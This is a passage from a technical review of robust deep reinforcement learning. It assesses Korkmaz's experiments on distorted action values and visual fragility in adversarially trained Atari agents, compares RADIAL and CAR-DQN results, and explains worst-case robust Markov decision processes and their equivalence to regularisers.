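Each swap also does little harm when the actions are that close. In the altered example, an agent forced to take its second choice would lose an extra 0.01 by picking the wrong one. Larger losses in a real game would require larger distortions or a great many small ones.

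### Forcing an agent to take its second choice

An action value is a prediction about what happens if the agent takes the action, so an experimenter can check it by making the agent do so. Korkmaz introduced a test of this kind in a 2021 workshop paper, *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*. She made a standard Atari agent and one trained with SA-DQN each take its second-ranked action in a randomly chosen share of states. The SA-DQN agent lost more of its score. In BankHeist, the standard agent's loss never exceeded 55%, even when she forced the second choice in a large share of states.

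Korkmaz suggested that the penalty emphasises keeping the top-ranked action in place more than getting the values right. She warned that this might inflate the values, but did not measure them. The 2026 paper adds the theorems, the measurements of the values, and a second version of the test in which the agent must take its lowest-ranked action. It also adds tests of RADIAL and CAR-DQN (which Korkmaz calls ORP, for "optimal robust policy").

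The measure in the 2026 paper is the *performance drop*:

drop = (normal score − score with forced actions) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

For example, an agent that normally scores 1,000 in a game with a minimum score of 0, and scores 600 with forced actions, has a drop of 0.4. Korkmaz measures the drop at many shares of forced states, from none to all, and takes the area under the resulting curve, which is the average drop across all shares. If the agent's values are in the right order, forcing the second-ranked action should lower the score less than forcing the lowest-ranked one.

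Her main table covers three games. It labels the robust agents only as "state-of-the-art", without naming the training method.

| Game | Agent | Second-ranked action forced | Lowest-ranked action forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Standard | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| BankHeist | Robust | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| RoadRunner | Robust | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Standard | 0.302 | 0.311 |
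| Freeway | Robust | 0.351 | 0.241 |

In all three games, the robust agents lose more than the standard agents when they take their second-choice action. This comparison alone is weak evidence that the robust agents' action values are wrong. A robust agent might have correct values and simply recover badly after any action it would not have chosen. It might also have predicted the larger loss, since Korkmaz finds that robust agents estimate a larger gap in value between their best and second-best actions.

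In every game, the action that a robust agent ranks lowest does less damage than the one it ranks second, by margins of 0.07 to 0.14, with standard errors of at most 0.015. Poor recovery from every mistake does not easily explain this order, because it would make the robust agents lose more than the standard agents in both columns, and they lose less when forced to take their lowest-ranked action. The robust agents rank the actions below the top one wrongly, in a way that affects the score.

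Korkmaz describes the robust agents' values for these actions as random, but random values would make the second-ranked and lowest-ranked actions about equally harmful, and the table shows a consistent reversal. The three-button example fits the table better. After the distortion, the agent ranks grey last even though it is the second-best choice, so forcing the lowest-ranked button would do less harm than forcing the second-ranked one.

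Another possible reason is that several commands in joystick games can have almost the same effect, such as moving right with or without pressing the fire button when firing does nothing useful. Their true values are almost equal, but the penalty pushes the agent to keep one clearly ahead of the other. A standard agent's second choice might be a near-copy of its first, which would explain a small drop, while a robust agent has pushed the near-copy down the ranking. Korkmaz doesn't report which actions the agents chose, so the table is not enough to confirm this.

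The standard agents' results also don't uniformly support her conclusion that reinforcement learning has an "inherent" grasp of these values. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, the standard agent's second choice is clearly better than its last. In Freeway, the two drops are 0.302 and 0.311. The difference of 0.009 is within the margin of error, so this test provides no evidence that the standard agent can tell its second-best action from its worst.

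An action value assumes that the agent takes the action once and then returns to its usual policy. Korkmaz describes this single-step test, but her curves come from forcing actions repeatedly, in up to 100% of states, which limits what they show about action values. When actions are forced in most states, the agent hardly follows its usual policy, and an action that is harmless once can do serious harm when repeated. Scores from runs with few forced actions would be closer to what the values predict.

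The paper gives standard errors but not how many separately trained agents each result is based on, and two training runs with the same settings can produce quite different agents. The training recipes can also differ. For RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues updated the network that supplies SA-DQN's training targets every 32,000 steps, compared with every 2,000 for the standard agent. If Korkmaz's agents followed the same recipe, the slower updates could explain some of the difference in that game.

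### RADIAL and CAR-DQN

Korkmaz reports the same pattern for the other two methods, but gives only curves, without summary numbers. In RoadRunner, forcing the second-ranked action reduced performance far more with RADIAL than with standard training, and forcing the lowest-ranked action reduced it less. The supplement also shows a larger drop with RADIAL for the second-ranked action in BankHeist.

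The result for CAR-DQN is the most surprising, because her theorem about the penalty does not apply to it. CAR-DQN's loss is itself a prediction error, measured at the worst nearby input and weighted towards the worst cases, so it has no separate penalty that could outweigh the prediction error.

Because Li and colleagues aim to make the largest error small, their theory requires accurate values for every action. An agent that achieved this would have a stable first choice and nearly correct values for the actions it doesn't take. On this view, better estimates make an agent more robust, so there would be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

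If Korkmaz's curves for CAR-DQN are representative, the trained agents fall well short of this ideal. One possible reason is that agents learn only from recorded steps. An agent that mostly takes its preferred action records few examples of the others, so training rarely corrects those actions' values. But this would also affect standard agents, so it doesn't explain why CAR-DQN does worse. Neither of Korkmaz's theorems explains it either, so robust training may distort these values in some way not yet identified.

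### Whether the values are too high

Korkmaz also plots the value each agent assigns to its preferred action. The robust agents assign higher values than the standard agents but earn similar scores, so she concludes that robust training causes overestimation. The supplement reports the same for RADIAL.

Standard Q-learning has this problem too. Its target uses the highest of several estimates, which is more likely to be one that is too high by chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver cite an older result by Thrun and Schwartz on the size of the effect. If the estimates for m equally good actions contain random errors of up to e in either direction, the target is too high by as much as

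γ × e × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

With 18 actions, errors of up to 0.1 and a γ of 0.99, the target can be 0.089 too high. Double Q-learning reduces this overestimate by using one network to choose the next action and another to value it. Korkmaz's standard agent uses double Q-learning, which makes it a better reference point than an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning, but its values are still estimates and can be too high or too low.

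A direct test of overestimation would compare each agent's values with the discounted return it then earns. If a network predicts 10 and the agent earns 8, the value is too high. Korkmaz instead compares one network's predictions with another's and relies on the agents' similar game scores. Two agents with the same score can have different discounted returns, because the one that collects its points earlier loses less to discounting. Zhang and colleagues also clip each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so their networks predict the return from clipped rewards rather than the game score. The higher values are consistent with overestimation, but this comparison cannot show how large it is.

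During training, overestimation would matter more than a wrong order among the inferior actions, because an inflated top value in one state raises the targets for the states that lead to it. An error in a lower-ranked value does not affect those targets unless that action becomes the top-ranked one.

Earlier researchers proposed that widening the gap in value between the best action and the rest would reduce overestimation. Korkmaz finds both a wider gap and higher values, which is evidence against widening the gap without limit. She proposes that training should widen it only as far as possible without changing the order of the other actions.

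Adversarial training can also be used to lower inflated values. *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (Lee and Lee, 2023) adds a dummy opponent to Q-learning, making learning a two-player game, to control overestimation. The opponent does not disturb the agent's observations, so the method has little in common with SA-DQN beyond the word "adversarial". Korkmaz's finding applies to training agents to keep their choices stable under small input changes, and her broader statements about "robust training" go further than her evidence.

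### From wrong values to poor generalisation

Korkmaz draws on neuroscience to argue that these values matter for generalisation. She cites brain-imaging studies in which people's brains encoded the values of options they did not choose as well as those they chose, and other work that links these values to learning and later decisions. She argues that standard agents resemble people in this respect and that robust training removes the resemblance. She calls the resulting values "misaligned", meaning that they no longer match human decision-making or the true order of the actions.

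The comparison makes the idea plausible, but people use the values of unchosen options in ways that an Atari agent does not. Whether losing these values harms an agent depends on how it uses them.

A deployed Q-learning agent that has stopped learning uses its value estimates only to choose the top-ranked action. On square 3 of the corridor, the true values are 10 for "right", 9 for "stay" and 8.1 for "left". Suppose robust training produces estimates of 10.6, 8 and 8.5, which wrongly rank "left" above "stay". The robot still goes right and earns the same return. Its return in an unfamiliar corridor also depends only on which action it ranks first in each state. A wrong order among the other actions in the old corridor might be a sign that the network has discarded information it will need in the new one, but its top choices there could equally well be correct.

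The values of the other actions matter as soon as the preferred action becomes unavailable. If the robot's motor cannot turn right for one step, the robot with accurate values waits, and its return falls from 10 to 9. The robot with distorted values goes left, and its return falls to 8.1. Korkmaz's forced-action test comes close to this situation and is good evidence that robust agents handle it worse. A safety system that blocks an agent's first choice and accepts its second would create the same problem.

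The values could also matter in further training, since it starts from the old ones. Suppose a new reward makes going left from square 3 worth 12, while going right is still worth 10, and each update closes a tenth of the remaining difference between the network's value for "left" and 12. If the network starts with "left" at 8.1, it needs 7 updates before "left" overtakes "right". If robust training had pushed "left" down to 5, the network would need 12 updates, so the agent would still learn the new task, but more slowly.

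This disadvantage depends on which action the new task favours. If the new reward makes "left" worse than before, an agent that already undervalues it has less to unlearn. Deep Q-learning agents also explore by sometimes choosing actions at random, so they will keep trying an undervalued action. An accurate ranking of actions for the old task is most useful when the two tasks are similar.

An agent that plans would have another use for these values. It simulates several possible sequences of actions before it moves, and may save time by exploring only the higher-ranked ones. If it ranks a good alternative last, it may never consider it. The agents in Korkmaz's experiments take the top-ranked action at each step without planning.

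Her experiments measure neither zero-shot generalisation nor transfer. The agents play the same three games they trained on, with the same rules and undisturbed images, and do not train further on anything new. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the penalties as sacrificing skills that enable generalisation.

To test the link, an experimenter would need to train agents with several penalty weights. They could then measure how badly each agent misorders its actions, how well it scores in changed environments, and how many steps it needs to learn a second task. If Korkmaz is right, the agents that order their actions worst should also generalise worst, even among agents that score equally in the unchanged environment. Her evidence about performance under changed conditions comes from her earlier experiments with altered Atari images.

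## How robustly trained agents cope with ordinary visual changes

Korkmaz's claim that robustness training harms generalisation rests mainly on an experiment she presented at the 2023 AAAI conference. She took Atari agents trained to resist tiny, carefully chosen changes to their input and altered their screens in ordinary ways, such as brightening or tilting the picture. She concluded that these agents were more fragile than agents with standard training.

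Her results support this for some mild changes, including a modest increase in brightness, but not for the stronger changes in her main comparison, where almost every agent failed. In tests on unseen Procgen levels, which measure generalisation more directly, RADIAL lowered agents' scores by between nothing and about a tenth.

### Altering the screen

Korkmaz compared standard agents that use double Q-learning with two kinds of robust agent, one trained with RADIAL and one with SA-DDQN, the double Q-learning version of SA-DQN. She altered every frame in one of six ways:

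- Brightness and contrast: multiply each pixel's value by α, then add β.
- Blur: replace each pixel with the median of the small square of pixels around it.
- Rotation: turn the picture by a few degrees at most.
- Shift: move the picture by one or two pixels.
- Perspective: move the corners slightly, as if a camera viewed the screen at an angle.
- Compression: discard fine detail, as saving a picture as a JPEG does.

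She measures the damage as the *impact*, which is the fall in score as a share of the largest possible fall, similar to the performance drop in her forced-action test. An impact of 0 means the change did not lower the agent's score, and an impact of 1 means the score fell as far as it could.

Each result averages ten runs. The paper doesn't specify whether these are ten separately trained agents or ten episodes played by the same one.

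Standard agents coped very badly with ordinary visual changes. In BankHeist, where they normally score about 1,300, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees cut the average score to 2, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction cut it to 13. These simple changes did as much damage as an attack optimised against the agent, which cut the score to 15. In JamesBond, most of them did more damage than the attack. Changing brightness and contrast, for example, had an impact of 0.913, compared with 0.451 for the attack.

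Korkmaz describes the changes as imperceptible because the altered frames usually score as close to the originals on a similarity measure based on image-recognition networks. But some would be easy to see. Her BankHeist setting for brightness and contrast, for example, raises a pixel value of 100 to 160 on a scale from 0 to 255. A human player would probably notice but could carry on playing.

### Changes that break every agent

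Korkmaz then applied the same changes, at the same strengths, to the robust agents in two of the games. The impacts were:

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
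| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Of the 36 impacts, 32 are above 0.95. At these strengths, the standard agents lost nearly all their performance, so the robust agents could hardly do worse than them. For example, if one agent fails when the brightness rises by 5 and another when it rises by 20, a test that raises it by 40 gives both an impact of 1 and hides the difference between them.

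The robust agents had room to do better than the standard agents, and in four cases they did so by more than 0.05 in impact. The standard agents' largest advantage was 0.038, for compression in Pong.

Most strikingly, blur in BankHeist lowered SA-DDQN's score by only 0.3% of the possible range, but it lowered the standard agent's by 98.3%, and RADIAL also failed badly. A local-invariance penalty therefore doesn't always make an agent more fragile under ordinary visual changes. RADIAL's failure in the same test shows that it is risky to generalise from one robust method to another.

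Korkmaz's theory links distorted action values to poor generalisation, which implies that RADIAL should have coped better than SA-DQN with the blurred screen, the opposite of what happened. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the paper that introduced RADIAL, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared agents' predicted values with the discounted returns they then earned in an episode of Freeway. SA-DQN consistently overestimated its returns, and its errors were larger than RADIAL's. The paper attributes this to SA-DQN's penalty, which requires the same lead for the preferred action even when two actions are almost equally good. One episode and one type of blur are weak evidence, but they do not support the link between distorted values and poor generalisation.

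### Milder changes in brightness

In a separate test, Korkmaz varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. She reports that standard agents did better than robust ones across a wide range of strengths. The clearest example was brightness. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the robust agents' performance collapse almost totally but had a negligible effect on the standard agent.

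This large difference is a practical disadvantage for the robust agents. A camera's exposure could easily drift by 20 levels out of 255, whereas an adversary with access to an agent's network and its incoming images is much rarer.

The result is partly due to the small size of the pixel changes used in training these agents. At ε = 1/255, the penalty covers brightening the whole picture by one level, but not by 3.1. Agents trained at this ε also begin to fail under larger attacks of the usual kind. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, tested RADIAL in BankHeist with a strong attack. RADIAL's score fell from 1,350 to 582 when the attack could change each pixel by 5 levels, and to 0 at 10 levels.

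Distance explains the collapse at 3.1 less well. When Oikarinen and colleagues attacked RADIAL in BankHeist with changes of up to 3 levels per pixel, it kept 1,348 of its 1,350 points. Brightening the picture by 3.1 levels is only a slightly larger change. Korkmaz's agents may have differed from theirs, or the collapse may have come in another game. The attack, PGD, may also have missed a harmful change. Running Korkmaz's brightness test on the agents that Oikarinen and colleagues released would help settle this with little effort.

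A related test could show whether the penalty itself causes the weakness. Wu and Vorobeychik trained agents against attacks that grew in small steps, starting each stage from the best agent of the previous one. Their most robust BankHeist agent scored 1,215 without an attack and 962 when the attack could change each pixel by 15 levels. In Pong, they report near-flawless play at 25 levels. The test would be to brighten the whole picture by 15 levels, which an attack of that size could also do. If these agents tolerated it, the problem would be that earlier agents were trained against changes that were too small. If they collapsed, Korkmaz would have a much stronger case.

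Oikarinen and colleagues, who developed RADIAL, did not claim that it protects against ordinary visual changes. They list brightness and contrast as future work and state that their method doesn't address changing environment conditions. They also avoid the term "certified defence", because certificates computed on some inputs guarantee nothing about unchecked inputs.

### Fine detail and broad changes

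Korkmaz explains the fragility in terms of *spatial frequency*, which is how quickly brightness varies across a picture. Fine texture has a high frequency, and a gradual change in brightness across the screen has a low one. She argues that training agents to resist high-frequency disturbances leaves them more vulnerable to those at other frequencies.

A row of four pixels is enough to illustrate the idea. Brightening the row adds 3 to every pixel. A fine-grained disturbance of the same size adds 3 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 3 from the second and fourth. Now take two units in a neural network:

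| | Brightening: +3, +3, +3, +3 | Fine-grained: +3, −3, +3, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that adds the four pixels | changes by 12 | no change |
| Unit that adds the first and third and subtracts the others | no change | changes by 12 |

An agent that relies on the subtracting unit is immune to brightening but easy to attack with a fine pattern. If robustness training makes the agent rely on the adding unit instead, it becomes vulnerable to changes in brightness rather than fine patterns.

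The main evidence that something like this happens comes from *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021). Korkmaz computed the smallest disturbances that would change an agent's preferred action, kept only those below 1/255 per pixel, and measured their strength at each frequency. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the disturbances that changed SA-DDQN's action had lower frequencies than those that changed the standard agent's.

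Korkmaz concludes that robust agents "may be more sensitive" to low-frequency disturbances. The caution is justified because the result has another explanation. For example, a standard agent might change its action when a fine pattern reaches a strength of 0.1 or a smooth one reaches 0.5. Robustness training could raise these thresholds to 0.9 for the fine pattern and 0.8 for the smooth one. The smallest effective disturbance would then be smooth instead of fine, as Korkmaz found, yet the robust agent would tolerate more of both. To show that the agent has become more sensitive to smooth changes, an experimenter would have to apply the same smooth change to both agents and compare the damage, as Korkmaz later did with brightness.

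She also reports that these disturbances overcame SA-DDQN's certified defence, so they must have occurred in states where the agent's choice had no valid certificate. Such states are much more common in some games than in others. Oikarinen and colleagues could certify 97.6% of the SA-DQN agent's actions in BankHeist but only 60.2% in RoadRunner.

The frequency account only partly fits the six visual changes. Blur removes fine detail, so an agent that has stopped relying on fine detail should tolerate it, as SA-DDQN did in BankHeist. But RADIAL also trains agents to resist small disturbances, and its agent failed the same test. Compression also removes fine detail, yet SA-DDQN lost 96% of its possible score range under it. The account is most plausible for brightness, where the reported difference between the agents is also clearest.

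### Weak points that move or remain

In the 2021 study, Korkmaz also mapped which pixels matter by setting each one to zero in turn and recording the loss in estimated value if the agent's preferred action changed. In Pong, the effect was spread over the equivalent of about 2,480 equally important pixels for the standard agent and about 4 for SA-DDQN. In BankHeist, the numbers were about 1,475 and 24.

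These numbers could be good news for robustness training. A pixel counts only if blanking it out changes the agent's choice, so fewer such pixels may mean fewer ways to mislead the agent. Korkmaz is more concerned about where the pixels are. In Freeway, SA-DDQN's sensitive pixels formed a regular grid, while the standard agent's lay along the path it takes through the game. She suggests that robustness training separates an agent's weak points from the features that matter to its play. But in RoadRunner, the standard agent's weak points lay in a part of the screen it could never visit.

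Robust agents also keep some of the weaknesses of standard agents. In Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, a disturbance computed for a standard agent in a single frame also damages other agents. She added the same disturbance to every frame of a new episode, sometimes in a different game, and kept it small enough that random noise of the same size did little harm. The impacts on SA-DDQN agents were:

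| Game played by the SA-DDQN agent | Random noise | Disturbance from the same game | Disturbance from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.0 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

For RoadRunner and Pong, the disturbance from another game came from CrazyClimber. An agent that had never played CrazyClimber lost more than half its possible score range. Korkmaz infers that Atari games share features that are useful for choosing actions but easy to disturb, and that robustly trained agents still learn these features.

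The experiment shows that SA-DDQN's protection is incomplete, but it doesn't show that SA-DDQN is worse than standard training. When the disturbance came from their own game, standard agents in RoadRunner had impacts of 0.961 under one attack and 0.649 under another, both higher than SA-DDQN's 0.397. In Pong, both kinds of agent collapsed. In BankHeist, the standard agent's impact was 0.764 under one attack and 0.118 under the other, so whether SA-DDQN's 0.758 is worse depends on which attack produced it.

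*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) presents a way to find an agent's most sensitive direction over many frames. For each frame, the method calculates the small change to the picture that would most quickly weaken the agent's preference for its chosen action. It then finds the pattern that these changes have most in common. The patterns for the robustly trained SA-DDQN were concentrated on small areas of the screen, in different places from the standard agents' patterns. In RoadRunner and Freeway, SA-DDQN's sensitivity also varied more from frame to frame than the standard agents' did.

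Korkmaz wrote in 2022 that robust and standard agents share the "exact same" sensitive directions, and in 2024 that robust training produces separate ones. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both hold if robustness training creates a new most sensitive direction without fully removing the agent's sensitivity to the old one. A disturbance along the old direction would then still do damage.

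This variation over time could matter in practice, because an agent that is stable in most frames but extremely sensitive in a few could do well in an average-case test and then fail at a critical moment. Korkmaz did not measure whether the sensitive frames were critical to the score, and she did not test the agents on new levels. All four studies are hers, so independent tests of the same agents would add more than another diagnostic method.

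### RADIAL on new Procgen levels

An altered Atari screen still shows a familiar game and layout. Oikarinen and colleagues went further by using PPO to train RADIAL agents on 200 levels of three Procgen games and testing them for 1,000 episodes on the full range of levels. In FruitBot, the agent collects fruit and avoids other objects. In CoinRun and Jumper, it has to find its way to a goal.

A PPO agent can either always take its most probable action or sample an action according to the probabilities. Oikarinen and colleagues report both. No adversary disturbed the agents in these results:

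| Game and way of acting | Standard, training levels | RADIAL, training levels | Standard, unseen levels | RADIAL, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot, most probable | 30.20 | 28.03 | 26.09 | 26.08 |
| FruitBot, sampled | 28.11 | 24.59 | 24.63 | 22.18 |
| CoinRun, most probable | 8.31 | 7.12 | 6.65 | 6.66 |
| CoinRun, sampled | 9.27 | 7.98 | 7.99 | 7.14 |
| Jumper, most probable | 8.69 | 6.59 | 4.22 | 3.85 |
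| Jumper, sampled | 8.90 | 8.09 | 5.84 | 5.52 |

When the agents take their most probable action, RADIAL matches standard training on unseen levels of FruitBot and CoinRun and performs slightly worse in Jumper. When they sample their actions, it performs worse in all three games, by about 10% in FruitBot, 11% in CoinRun and 5% in Jumper. Both differences in Jumper could be due to chance.

If each agent used whichever way of acting scored better in each game, the two would tie in FruitBot at 26.1, and the standard agent would lead by 7.99 to 7.14 in CoinRun and by 5.84 to 5.52 in Jumper. This suggests that robustness training lowers scores modestly, a much milder effect than the blocked generalisation that Korkmaz describes. As with the Atari scores, the reported errors cover only differences between episodes.

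Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that the gap between scores on training and unseen levels is often smaller for RADIAL. In CoinRun, it falls from 1.66 to 0.46 when the agents take their most probable action. But scores on unseen levels are almost identical, so the gap shrinks almost entirely because RADIAL scores lower on the training levels.

RADIAL's advantage under attack carried over to new levels. When an adversary could change each pixel's value by up to 5, the standard agent scored 8.51 on unseen FruitBot levels and the RADIAL agent scored 25.81, even though it had trained with changes of at most 1.

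The CoinRun results are less informative than they look. Wu and Vorobeychik left the game out of their tests because they found that repeating a single action could earn about as much as RADIAL at any attack size. RADIAL scored 6.66 on unseen levels without an attack and 6.67 under the strongest one, but an agent that ignored the screen and repeated one action would be just as stable. Oikarinen and colleagues don't report which actions the agent took, so its score may depend little on what the screen shows.

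Wu and Vorobeychik instead tested their own method on FruitBot and Jumper, reporting the median of three training runs. In FruitBot, their agents earned more than the standard agent even without an attack, and resisted changes of up to 20 levels per pixel. In Jumper, their agents scored over twice as much as the standard agent under attacks of 10 levels or more. They report that the agents also did well on unseen game levels. The FruitBot result would be hard to explain if training against small disturbances inevitably reduced generalisation.

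Variety in training may partly explain the difference between Atari and Procgen. An Atari agent always sees the same few layouts in the same position and colours, so it can depend on the exact values of particular pixels. A Procgen agent trained on 200 levels has to cope with many backgrounds and layouts. When Oikarinen and colleagues varied the number of FruitBot training levels, RADIAL was competitive on unseen levels except when it trained on only 10. The variety in an Atari game is closer to that of 10 levels than 200, so robustness training may do more harm where agents have little variety to learn from. Testing this would require applying the same penalty with several different amounts of training variety and in more games.

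The network's design also matters. A standard agent trained with A3C, an older algorithm that also learns action probabilities, scored 1,109 in BankHeist without an attack and 1,103 when an attack could change each pixel by one level. The standard Q-learning agent scored 30 under the same attack. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the difference to the A3C network's pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch and so filter out many slight changes, and to the greater randomness of its training. Korkmaz's main comparison uses only Q-learning agents, and agents with a different network might rank differently on a shifted or blurred screen.

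### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers studied the same trade-off earlier in image classification, where a network labels pictures. Adversarially trained classifiers usually label ordinary pictures less accurately than standard classifiers do. One explanation, which Korkmaz adopts in her 2022 paper, is that pictures contain faint patterns that help predict the label but are easy to disturb. A robust network learns not to use these patterns, so it loses the accuracy they provided.

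In 2020, Salman and colleagues found that this loss need not carry over to new tasks. They took networks trained on one large set of pictures and trained them further on other sets, a process called fine-tuning. The robust networks were often more accurate on the new sets than the standard ones, although they had been less accurate on the original pictures. The features that remain after robustness training may be more widely useful than the faint patterns it removes.

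If the same is true of agents, a robust agent could do worse than an ordinarily trained one on a brightened screen and still learn a second game faster. Korkmaz, Oikarinen and colleagues, and Wu and Vorobeychik all tested agents without retraining them on a new task, so their results cannot confirm or rule this out. Retraining both kinds of agent on a second Atari game would test it.

The result would depend on whether the network's last layer, which turns the features that earlier layers detect into action values, is replaced before the second game. Replacing it would remove much of the distortion that Korkmaz found in the action values, so the experiment would mainly test whether the earlier features are useful. Keeping it would also test whether the distorted values slow learning. Running the experiment both ways would separate these two effects, which Korkmaz treats as one in her account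 of lost generalisation.

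## Training against the worst version of an environment

The penalties covered so far protect an agent against small errors in what it observes. Other methods prepare it for changes in the environment itself, such as a heavier body or a floor with less grip, by training it on the versions in which it does worst. On simulated robots, these methods have usually raised scores under altered physics, and the main study that also measured scores under the original physics found little or no loss there. But a policy trained for the worst case can be needlessly cautious in other conditions, and researchers have hardly measured how much more this caution lowers scores as they train agents for a wider range of changes.

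### The robust decision process

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single training environment with an uncertainty set U of possible environments. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, define the robust value of a policy π as its lowest value anywhere in the set:

robust value of π = min over (P, r) in U of the value of π under P and r

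Here P gives the probability of each next state and r gives the rewards. The aim is to find the policy with the highest robust value, which is the policy's value in whichever environment in the set is worst for it.

Suppose the corridor robot is on square 3, and "right" works with a probability between 0.5 and 1 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. If "right" always works, its value is 10. If it works half the time, its value v satisfies v = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9v, which gives 9.09. The robust value of always going right is therefore 9.09.

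Finding the best robust policy can be intractable in general. Most methods therefore assume that the set of environments is *rectangular*, which means that the worst case can be chosen separately in each state. This can add environments that could not exist. For example, a robot might carry a load that pulls it either left or right for the whole journey. It loses 30 points at the first bend only if the load pulls left, and 30 at the second only if the load pulls right. The real worst case is a loss of 30, but a rectangular set also includes a load that pulls left at the first bend and right at the second, for a loss of 60. An agent trained on that set therefore prepares for a change of direction that cannot happen.

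### Ten floors and two ways of walking

Even a realistic uncertainty set can lead to excessive caution. In this invented example, a robot may have to walk on any of ten floors, and its designers have two policies to choose from:

| Floor | Policy A | Policy B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| The tenth | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Policy A walks fast and falls over on the tenth floor. Policy B shuffles everywhere. The better choice depends on the objective:

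| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 90 | 40 | A |
| Average over the worst 20% of floors | 50 | 40 | A |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 40 | 60 | A |
| Lowest return | 0 | 40 | B |

The average over a worst fraction is called the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Here the worst 20% is two floors, where A scores 0 and 100. A smaller fraction gives the tenth floor more weight, and B becomes the better choice once the fraction falls below a sixth. At 10%, only the tenth floor counts, so CVaR equals the strict worst case. EPOpt, a method that trains on randomly varied physics, uses this kind of objective.

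*Regret* is the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the return the policy earns there. A's largest regret is 40, on the tenth floor, and B's is 60, on each of the other nine, so minimising the largest regret favours A. If a better walker could earn 100 on the tenth floor, A's regret there would be 100, and this objective would favour the more cautious B. But if every policy scored 0 on that floor, A would have no regret anywhere, while the worst-case return would be 0 for both policies and could not be used to choose between them.

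A strict worst-case objective also does not reward better scores on the easy floors. A third policy that scored 100 on the first nine floors and 40 on the tenth would clearly be better than B, but it would have the same robust value, so once training has found B, the objective does not push it towards the better policy.

Removing the tenth floor from the uncertainty set reverses the result, because A's lowest return is then 100. The choice of set can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm. An agent with perfectly accurate action values would still choose B under this objective, so B's caution is a separate drawback from the distorted values that Korkmaz describes.

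### Regularisers that are worst-case objectives in disguise

Some regularisers have exactly the same effect as a worst-case objective. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), Derman, Geist and Mannor proved this for penalties on the policy's action probabilities. Each of these penalties corresponds to a set of possible changes in the rewards. A 2023 paper extends the work to larger problems.

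For example, a robot can take one of two routes, with rewards of 10 and 9.5. An adversary can change both rewards, as long as the square root of the summed squares of the changes is at most 2. If the robot always takes the first route, the adversary does the most damage by lowering that route's reward by 2, which leaves the robot with 8. If the robot flips a coin to choose, the adversary does the most damage by lowering each reward by 1.41, which leaves the robot with an average of 9.75 − 1.41 = 8.34. Flipping the coin is therefore more robust. Subtracting a penalty of 2‖π‖ from the average original reward, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the action probabilities, gives the same two totals without a search for the worst rewards.

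Other common regularisers have their own sets. In this table, π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and d(a) is the probability that a fixed reference policy takes it:

| Regulariser | Penalty | Changes in the reward for action a that the set allows |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | α‖π‖ | any, if the root of the summed squares over all actions is at most α |
| Entropy | Σ π(a) ln π(a) | ln(1/π(a)) or more |
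| KL divergence | Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/d(a)) | ln(d(a)/π(a)) or more |
| Tsallis entropy | (‖π‖² − 1)/2 | (1 − π(a))/2 or more |

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and many popular algorithms reward it. Its uncertainty set is odd because it contains only increases in reward. If a policy takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the set contains increases of at least 0.11 in the reward for the first action and at least 2.30 for the second, so entropy protects against neglected actions becoming relatively more rewarding. KL divergence from an even reference policy gives changes of at least −0.59 and +1.61, so that set does include a cut in the reward for the favoured action. Yet in a task that never ends, the two regularisers favour the same policy, because they differ only by a constant. A regulariser can therefore correspond to more than one set, and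 none of these sets includes a change in the environment's physics.

To cover changed physics, Derman and colleagues add a second term to the penalty:

penalty = α_r‖π‖ + α_P γ‖v‖‖π‖

The constants α_r and α_P limit the changes in the rewards and in the transition probabilities, and ‖v‖ measures the size of the state values. The second term depends on the values because the agent loses more reward by ending up in the wrong state when some states are worth much more than others. On a grid of 25 squares, evaluating a policy with this penalty took 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds for solving the worst-case problem directly.

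The proof that this method converges requires, among other things, that α_P be below (1 − γ)/(γ√n), where n is the number of states. With γ at 0.99 and 10,000 states, that limit is about 0.0001. Measuring the changes differently removes the dependence on n, but the limit still shrinks as γ approaches 1.

### What entropy protects against

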